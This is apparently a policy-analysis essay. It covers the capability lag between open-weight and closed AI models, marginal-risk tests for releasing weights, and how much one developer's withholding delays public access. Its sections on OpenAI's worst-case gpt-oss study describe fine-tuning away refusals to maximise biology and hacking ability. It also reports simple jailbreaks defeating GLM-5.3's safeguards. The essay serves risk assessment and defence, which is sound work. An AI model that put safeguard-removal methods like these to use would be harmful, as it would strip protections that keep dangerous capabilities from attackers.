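The private figure is probably somewhat too high, though. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies instead of the developers' own services. These companies sometimes set the models up badly, which can lower their scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics test, FrontierMath, and testers had to send questions from the ARC puzzle tests to closed developers' servers. If this gave closed models an advantage, they would have reached some scores too early, making the measured lag longer. These problems could explain part of the difference between public and private tests, but probably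 not a factor of nearly two.

Hacking ability should be measured separately because general scores are a poor guide to it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model it had found for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one on the 32-step network that Kimi K3 later completed once in ten attempts. In these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

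AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it had only a few networks for testing them. A model that stalls halfway through one may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at keeping a long plan going. The lag of four to seven months was still an improvement for open models, as AISI's internal tests of models from the first nine months of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

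The gap may have stopped narrowing after that. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce them. CAISI, the American institute, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on a hacking index. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture, so open models trail by more than the general indexes suggest in at least one subject besides hacking.

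A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch reported later in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

All these estimates use the best open-weight models of any size, which need a data centre to run, so someone with a good home computer has to wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

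### Was the gap smallest around DeepSeek-R1?

In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had since grown on both private and public tests. This fits how many people remember R1, as the moment when open models nearly caught up.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) found almost the reverse. The analysis used version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and included only the 23 open-weight models that had beaten every earlier open-weight model. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3, which was released less than four weeks before R1. The narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026.

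DeepSeek-V3's 9.8-month lag looks doubtful. It comes from matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus in Epoch's October 2025 data, 132.3 to 126.8. The first closed models to reach V3's level there were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released only 105 days before V3. The two estimates probably differ because version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index uses tests chosen for 2026 models, including tests of agents working in a computer terminal. V3 was not built for such work. Older models do so badly on these tests that their ranking is partly luck, as yaroslavvb acknowledges for 2023 models.

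However, the gap was unusually wide just before R1, and other data confirm this. In Epoch AI's own tests, o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's small Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 on hard competition mathematics. R1 then came within about 4 points of o1 on GPQA Diamond, according to DeepSeek's figures. This sudden narrowing of the gap probably explains much of R1's reputation.

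How far R1 trailed the frontier also depends on the subject. In competition mathematics it matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had announced 46 days earlier. Raschka's index, which covers more subjects, puts R1 130 days behind the frontier. That is a larger gap than Llama 3.1 405B had the previous summer or either leading Kimi model had in 2026. Epoch's index shows the gap closing completely in 2024, before R1 existed. So R1 doesn't mark the smallest gap on the general indexes. The claim that the gap has grown since R1 is stronger for private tests, where open models have less chance to benefit from tuning.

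Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, began with the gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking steadily since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate Artificial Analysis benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index, while the lag had grown moderately on most of the others.

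Open models seem to have caught up quickly in programming, which counts for a lot in recent indexes, and to have stood still or slipped in other subjects. On 3 December, the date given by the straight-line extrapolation, Raschka published figures showing Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. He used a different index, so this isn't an exact test of the extrapolation, but Dborin was right not to believe it.

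### Dividing history into eras

Developers stop caring about a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, and no single set of tests can distinguish between the models of 2023 and also between those of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), therefore divides the history into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. The early era ran from ChatGPT to mid-2024, the reasoning era began with o1-preview, and the agent era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

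The researchers ran most of the tests themselves. On each benchmark, they set the era's best result to 100 and scaled the other results to it, then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. In the early era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2's largest model scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. When R1 appeared, it trailed o1 by only 12.1 points.

Cloutier and colleagues then measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 caught up after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era and call the trend remarkably consistent.

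This trend is fragile because it covers only three eras and depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. Raschka's index treats the original R1 as the equal of o1-preview, which it followed by 130 days, or 4.3 months. If that is the right date for the reasoning era, open models took slightly longer to catch up in the agent era, and the lag has not halved. The start of the agent era is also a matter of judgement. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the study's own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

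Comparing open models with the first closed model of an era also doesn't measure how far they trail the newest closed models. The two leading closed developers released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7.

By August 2026, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests SemiAnalysis had chosen. Taken alone, that result would mean that open models had caught up completely. But SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model was better. They also thought the scores were a limited guide because developers can easily build training exercises that imitate a public test. Raschka's broader index put Kimi K3 three months behind the closed frontier at release.

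### Closed models that nobody else can use

All these lags are measured from the day a closed developer released its model. The developer had the model before then, often for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

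The lag is longer if those delays are counted. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that model's release. On the same assumption about Mythos, it did so 289 days after Anthropic first had a model that good. Epoch likewise warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

Open-weight developers also hold models back before release, so only the difference between their delay and closed developers' delay should count against them. Cloutier and colleagues argue that closed developers' long waits are not new, so the waits can't explain why open models seemed to be catching up faster in 2026. But if closed developers started waiting much longer, the published lag would shrink even if open models made no extra progress.

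The starting date for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. A company choosing between two models cares only about what it can buy, so it counts from the closed model's commercial release. Someone preparing for attacks with freely available models has to count from the day defenders could begin testing the closed model. Before a public release, those defenders may be only the developer and a few partners.

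### New methods and computing power

The gap has tended to widen when a closed developer found a new way to train models and to narrow as others worked out how to do it. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after o1-preview, and it published its method, so other open-weight developers could build on it.

Followers also need much less computing power. Epoch's data include estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train many models, and three pairs with similar scores on its index show the difference:

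| Closed model | Operations | Open-weight model | Operations | Released later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 months |

Kimi K2.5 scored about two points less than GPT-5, and Epoch calls its estimate of the computation used for GPT-5 speculative. But even if that estimate is three times too high, Moonshot came close to GPT-5's level with about a quarter of the computation. Better designs, better data, published research or distillation could explain the difference, but these figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

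Computation alone can't give a closed developer a lasting lead. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher after training with about a ninetieth as much computation.

More computation would probably still bring open models closer. Open models caught up on Epoch's measure in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B matched the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had trained Llama with more computation than Epoch estimates for Claude. No Chinese developer was training models at that scale in early 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, used about a quarter as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B.

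According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. Open models' lag behind closed ones has not grown to match. Much of the new equipment runs models for customers instead of training them, and Epoch thinks demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. The spending may have kept the lag from shrinking further, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

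### Distillation

The clearest experiment on distillation is DeepSeek's own, in which Qwen2.5-32B did far better at competition mathematics after training on R1's answers than after direct reinforcement learning. Learning from a stronger model can therefore save a great deal of work. However, DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, and closed developers try to hide their models' reasoning.

It is much harder to say how far distillation from closed models has shortened the lag. American security agencies allege that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 this way, and the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. If that accusation is true, the copying can explain only part of Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for just 37 days when Moonshot announced its model. That was enough time to influence the last stages of training, but not to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot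 could also have learned from earlier closed models.

Distillation can shorten the lag but can't remove it, because developers can't copy a teacher model until it is available. It helps most with skills that show up in written answers. That may be one reason open models do better on familiar public tests than on private ones, although tuning them to the public tests would have the same effect.

If distillation has done much to keep open models close behind closed ones, open models that finish training after Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 should trail by longer. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 would be a better test of this than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released only weeks after the change and must have mostly trained before it.

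### Chips

GLM-5.5 is also an imperfect test, because the American licensing rule for chips in overseas data centres took effect soon afterwards, on 19 November. Earlier controls on chip sales had not stopped DeepSeek from overtaking Llama, and Chinese developers could get around them by renting chips abroad, which the new rule is meant to prevent.

Moonshot reportedly expects that, without overseas computing power, the time between its major releases would at least double. For a rough estimate of the possible effect on the lag, suppose that Moonshot were the only developer at the front of the open tier and that each new model still arrived 64 days behind the closed frontier. By the formula L₀ + I/2, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from about five months to about eight. The lag just before each release would rise from about eight months to about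 fourteen.

That calculation probably overstates the effect of longer intervals between Moonshot's releases, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba release models in between. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a developer with fewer chips is further behind on release day. The rule had been in force for only two weeks by early December, and a model takes months to train, so any effect on releases would appear in 2027.

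If Chinese developers had published nothing, American developers would still have kept open models within about six months of the closed frontier on 3 December, when the actual gap was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind that day, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The six-month estimate assumes that American developers could have built their models without learning from the Chinese ones.

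## Release decisions that weighed what rivals had already released

A new open-weight model is usually weaker than the best closed models, and often weaker than another open-weight model, so its developer can argue that releasing it adds little danger because attackers already have something as good. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta could have used it for Muse Spark Open in October 2026, but the safety passage of its announcement didn't mention a competitor.

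### Where the test came from

The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it. An earlier policy brief had recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which also lists the six steps of the assessment. Take a bank that fears criminals will use a new open-weight model to write fraudulent emails to its customers:

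1. Specify the threat. Criminals want customers to type their passwords into a fake website.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models. Criminals already write such emails by hand or with closed chatbots.
3. List the existing defences. Email providers filter messages, and the bank asks for a second proof of identity.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Researchers could test whether emails written with the model fool more people or cost less.
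5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. The filters may catch the new emails just as well.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose 3% of people fall for the hand-written emails and 3.2% for those written with the model. The model has added only 0.2 percentage points. But if it also lets one criminal write a hundred times as many personal emails, the added risk is large. The bank would miss this if it had defined the threat only as more persuasive writing.

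Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. They attributed some of the disagreement among researchers to studying different parts of the problem under different assumptions. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, also assessed marginal risk in its report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists.

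The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. A strong open-weight model adds a great deal to what someone can do with a search engine, but much less to what they can do with the best closed model, because open models have trailed closed ones almost continuously since 2023. A developer that counted every ability of every closed model as "already available" would hardly ever find a reason to withhold weights.

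### Rivals in the developers' own policies

Meta's 2025 framework reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The word "uniquely" suggests a comparison with other tools. If a competitor had already published a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it.

This left a gap, because the next level down covered models that would help significantly without making the catastrophe possible. Read literally, the definitions excluded from both levels a model that made the catastrophe possible but wasn't the only one to do so. Meta would probably have treated such a model as high-risk and kept it inside the company, but it could have argued otherwise based on the wording.

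In April 2026 Meta replaced the policy with a second version, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps "uniquely enable" as one of two ways a model can reach the critical level. But a model now reaches the high level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whether or not other models could do the same. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

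The new version is also clearer about what Meta compares its models with. It covers only outcomes that people cannot bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", and its main cyberattack scenarios compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Meta's baseline is therefore a world without such models, and it does not change when Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a better model.

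One sign of high risk is a model that completes a realistic attack on a corporate network at least once in ten attempts without setting off an alarm. Meta would have to rate its own model high risk for doing this, even if anyone could already download a Chinese model that did the same.

Competitors' models still affect Meta's release decisions in other ways. For each new model, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', and tests them to anticipate risks and decide which safeguards might work. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it also considers test results and reported incidents from other models. A manager who wanted to approve a release could therefore cite a competitor's model, but could not use it to change the thresholds.

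OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 dealt with competitors more directly. If another developer releases a system with high or critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

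The last of these conditions is easy to meet if the competitor has published weights, because almost any monitoring is more protective than none. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI would apply it when the competitor's model was already available. Outsiders could most easily check the public acknowledgement, which at least prevents OpenAI from relaxing its standards quietly.

DeepSeek went further. The policy it published and then removed in December 2026 defined release tiers entirely by comparison with existing open-weight models. Each time Moonshot or Z.ai published a model with more of some dangerous ability, DeepSeek could publish a more dangerous one after only an ordinary safety assessment. Staff were to consider accumulated risk only when a model at least equaled the strongest open-weight one.

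### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss before it released the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier developers had mostly reported how often a released model refused harmful requests. Attackers can remove those refusals, so the researchers removed them and then trained the model further to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

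The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. OpenAI's framework also tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, but they left this out because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and more fine-tuning was unlikely to get it there.

Further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. The released model scored 0 on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored higher than the approximate expert score of 20%.

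For biology, the researchers compared the retrained model with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that does not refuse requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

| Test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
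|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Significantly better |
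| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Virology and other laboratory knowledge | About level | About 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web browsing |

Even after retraining, gpt-oss scored below the 54% that a strong human expert achieves on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology-related training data for gpt-oss. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability and no such reduction. An attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

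The researchers tested hacking with puzzles in which the model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text, and with five small simulated networks. Retraining improved the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points.

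Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably discourage an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. These weaknesses made the model safer in 2025, but they were also the ones developers were working hardest to fix in every agent.

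### How the results supported release

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which OpenAI published with the models, describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the high level of capability for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI thought it would not, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

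Rivals' releases mattered only for the second question. The first depended on a fixed level, although OpenAI's definition of that level also includes a comparison. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", meaning help they would not otherwise have.

Some of OpenAI's choices made the study stricter than it had to be. A few weeks earlier, the company had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as high-risk in biology. It could have pointed out that gpt-oss was safer than ChatGPT Agent, but it compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had rated below high. It also retrained only its own model. Retraining the rival open-weight models would probably have raised their scores and reduced gpt-oss's advantage.

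Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The finding that another model usually scored "at or near" gpt-oss comes from tests of the version OpenAI released, without web browsing. It doesn't cover the worst-case version, which was generally the most capable open-weight model tested. The hacking tests also included no rival open-weight models, so the study's conclusion about cyberattacks depends on gpt-oss being weak at hacking in absolute terms.

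The best evidence that gpt-oss advanced the open frontier comes from TroubleshootingBench. Experts with doctorates wrote its questions from procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Both the released and the retrained gpt-oss beat the rival models on this benchmark by a statistically significant margin.

Using o3 as the upper limit also understates what an attacker gains from an open-weight model. The researchers tested o3 without refusals to represent someone who had tricked the public version into answering. But that person would still be using OpenAI's servers, where the company could notice and stop them, so an open-weight model that equals o3 on the SecureBio tests is more useful to a criminal than o3.

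Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small but warned that their results were noisy. They had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more from the model. The evidence was still good enough to support the release, mainly because the fully retrained model stayed below the high level. The comparison with rivals alone would have been much less convincing.

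### What Meta said about Muse Spark Open

By October 2026 Meta had a stronger case than OpenAI had had for citing rivals' releases to justify its own. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, while GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Kimi K3 scored 44. Anyone could already download the two stronger models. The index measures general ability, so Meta would have needed separate comparisons for hacking and biology.

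In the safety passage of its announcement, Meta relied on its own thresholds and on what it called "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It didn't argue that the release was safe because Chinese models were already available.

This fits the April framework, under which a model that stays below the thresholds needs no such justification. Meta judged the model under a later policy, though, so the April rules may not have carried over unchanged. The announcement also leaves out whether the model lacked dangerous abilities from the start or Meta relied on safety training to reduce the risk. If Meta relied on safety training, others could undo it by retraining the model. The April rules require Meta to test an open release against attackers who can do this.

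In April, Meta promised to publish an evaluation report for every major release, open or closed, with the reasons for its decision and test results for comparable models. If the report on Muse Spark Open followed those rules, it would show how the model's dangerous abilities compare with those of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, even if Meta gave those comparisons no weight when it approved the release.

Meta often mentioned its rivals when promoting Muse Spark Open. It claimed that the model matched and sometimes beat similar Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang expects open models to dominate AI and wants their development to be centred in the United States. Wang also expected Chinese developers to use the model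 and thought that would be good. These are reasons to compete with Chinese models, and they would apply equally to a dangerous model and a safe one.

Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced models, such as Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had already written in his 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In September 2026, Meta declined to say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

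The model Meta did publish was the older Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Choosing an older model limits the risk but also protects Meta's sales of newer ones, so the choice is poor evidence of which reason mattered more. Kitson points out that the choice also seems inconsistent with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

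### A baseline that rises with each release

The trouble with comparing a model to the best one available is that each release changes the comparison for the next. Suppose developers agree that a new open-weight model is acceptable if it scores no more than d points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability. If the best score today is B₀, then after n releases it can be as high as

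B₀ + n × d.

Suppose today's best model scores 40, and a model scoring 60 would give a novice real help with a biological weapon. If developers regard 4 points as insignificant, five releases scoring 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60 would take publicly available models from the safe level to the dangerous one. Every developer would pass the test and could truthfully say that its model added very little to what was already available.

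Four points is a realistic step, in the middle of the range by which the retrained gpt-oss beat DeepSeek-R1 on the SecureBio tests. Real scores don't correspond so neatly to danger, though, and a jump from 56 to 60 might matter far more than one from 40 to 44. The steps can also come quickly, because several companies take turns in the lead and each can cite the others' models, or even its own previous one.

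Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases pushed open models to high or critical levels without any single release making a large jump.

Models' hacking ability has already increased a lot in this way. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish even the easiest simulated network in OpenAI's tests without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different network. Nobody decided whether the total increase was acceptable, because each developer considered only its own next model.

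One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers in the example had to measure every model against the original score of 40, the model scoring 44 would pass and the one scoring 48 would not. Meta's April framework comes close to this by using a world without general-purpose AI as its baseline.

### The reply that a fixed threshold ignores the world

A fixed threshold can forbid a release that would do no harm. Suppose Meta found that Muse Spark Open could help a criminal write exploits, but that Kimi K3 would help the same criminal more. Withholding Muse Spark Open would protect nobody from that criminal, and a small security company would lose a model it could have run on its own machines. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a model that only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk.

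The problem will grow if models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. A company that held its releases to a fixed capability threshold might then be unable to release any useful model, even if much more dangerous ones had been public for a year.

This objection is good when the rival's model is a real substitute, but a higher score doesn't make it one. At the same compression, Kimi K3 needs more than three times as much memory as Muse Spark Open, which fits on two desktop computers. A criminal might prefer the weaker model to avoid renting servers from a company that could notice the attack. Aleinikov also puts Muse Spark Open's cost at $0.84 per task, compared with $2 for its competition. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scores left out such differences, including how easily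 people can run or fine-tune a model.

A comparison with rivals' models on release day can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example, because better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past the model's refusals. It proposes explicit triggers for retesting a model, which could at least warn defenders.

Developers could answer both objections by setting a fixed threshold and making an exception only when a model already available offers the same help. They would have to retrain both models for harm and show that the same attacker could get the same help from the available one at a similar cost. OpenAI didn't do this with its rivals' models because it lacked the capacity to retrain them all, and smaller companies would find it harder still. The exception would also let the most careless developer set the standard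 for the rest. If Moonshot published a model above the threshold, every company with a similar model could use it to justify its own release.

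## How much one developer's restraint changes

Withholding a model's weights keeps them from attackers only until another developer publishes a comparable model. The delay is

B = T_other − T_own,

where T_own is the day the developer would have published its weights and T_other is the day another developer publishes comparable ones. If comparable weights are already public, B is zero. "Comparable" has to mean comparable in the ability that causes the concern, because two models with the same general score can be very different at hacking.

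### A developer behind the open leader

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, a stronger model, 80 days earlier. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, also stronger, on 14 August and planned to withhold its weights for two weeks, so they became public around 28 August. Lambert's date of 18 August is too early for the weights. If Meta had not released its model, anyone could still have downloaded a better one, so B is zero for general capability.

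A stronger model isn't always a practical substitute, since it may be harder to run. Kimi K3, for example, is more than three times the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open. But GLM-5.3 is slightly smaller than Muse Spark Open, with 753 billion parameters (40 billion active) compared with 816 billion (42 billion active). Anyone who can run one can probably run the other.

Meta's model could still have led in some particular skill. Muse Spark Open accepts images, for example, while GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so a danger that involved interpreting photographs would need its own comparison. Meta's model is unlikely to have led in hacking, though. The original Muse Spark scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. The later version that Meta published may have done better, but it would have had to improve enormously to pass GLM-5.3.

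### The open leader

If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3, the public would have waited about 32 days, from 27 July to 28 August, for GLM-5.3. The two models tied at 60 points on that summer's version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than Kimi K3, scoring 54.4% to Kimi K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking on 16 October, 49 days after its weights came out. Withholding the weights would therefore have delayed open access to that level of hacking ability by at least seven weeks.

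Z.ai's delay did account for two of those weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but even good safeguards would not have lasted once the weights were public. Any flaws that Z.ai's partners fixed during the two weeks were a more lasting benefit.

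The lead can also change hands in less time than it takes to build a new base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to later training on the same base model, and adds that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

### A closed developer

A closed developer that declines to publish its best model delays the public's access to open weights that good by roughly the lag between closed and open models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it went on sale, people would have had an open model that good 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro. That figure may be slightly low, because Fable 5.1 may be somewhat better than the open model Raschka matched it with.

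One developer's restraint delays some abilities in open models longer than others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. By CAISI's tests, OpenAI kept GPT-5.2's general capability out of open models for about six months by withholding its weights, and Anthropic kept Opus 4.6's hacking ability out for about four months in the same way. Epoch AI's estimates instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general capability, so a developer worried about cyberattacks shouldn't rely on one set of hacking tests.

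The table uses the day a closed model went on sale as the day its developer could have published the weights:

| Model | Could have been public from | Comparable weights from another developer | Time bought by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | About 32 days |
| GLM-5.3, for hacking (Z.ai) | About 28 August | None by 16 October | At least 49 days |
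| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November | None by 3 December | At least 29 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, for hacking (Anthropic) | February | GLM-5.2, 16 June | About 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April | Kimi K3, 27 July | 95 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 64 days |

Closed developers sell access to their models, so attackers may be able to use them before comparable open weights are released, though only under the developer's supervision. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards.

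### An illustration with several rivals

The more rivals a developer has, the sooner one of them is likely to publish. A simple model illustrates this, though it leaves out a great deal. Suppose n rivals are working independently on a comparable model and each needs m months on average. Suppose also that their arrival times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a rival that hasn't released its model yet is as likely to do so next week as in any other week. The chance that one rival has released nothing after t months is e^(−t/m). For all n rivals together, it is

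P(no release by t) = (e^(−t/m))^n = e^(−nt/m),

which is an exponential distribution with a mean of m/n. If m is six months, the results are:

| Rivals | Expected wait | Chance that nobody has released after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 61% |
| 2 | 3 months | 37% |
| 3 | 2 months | 22% |
| 4 | 1.5 months (about six weeks) | 14% |

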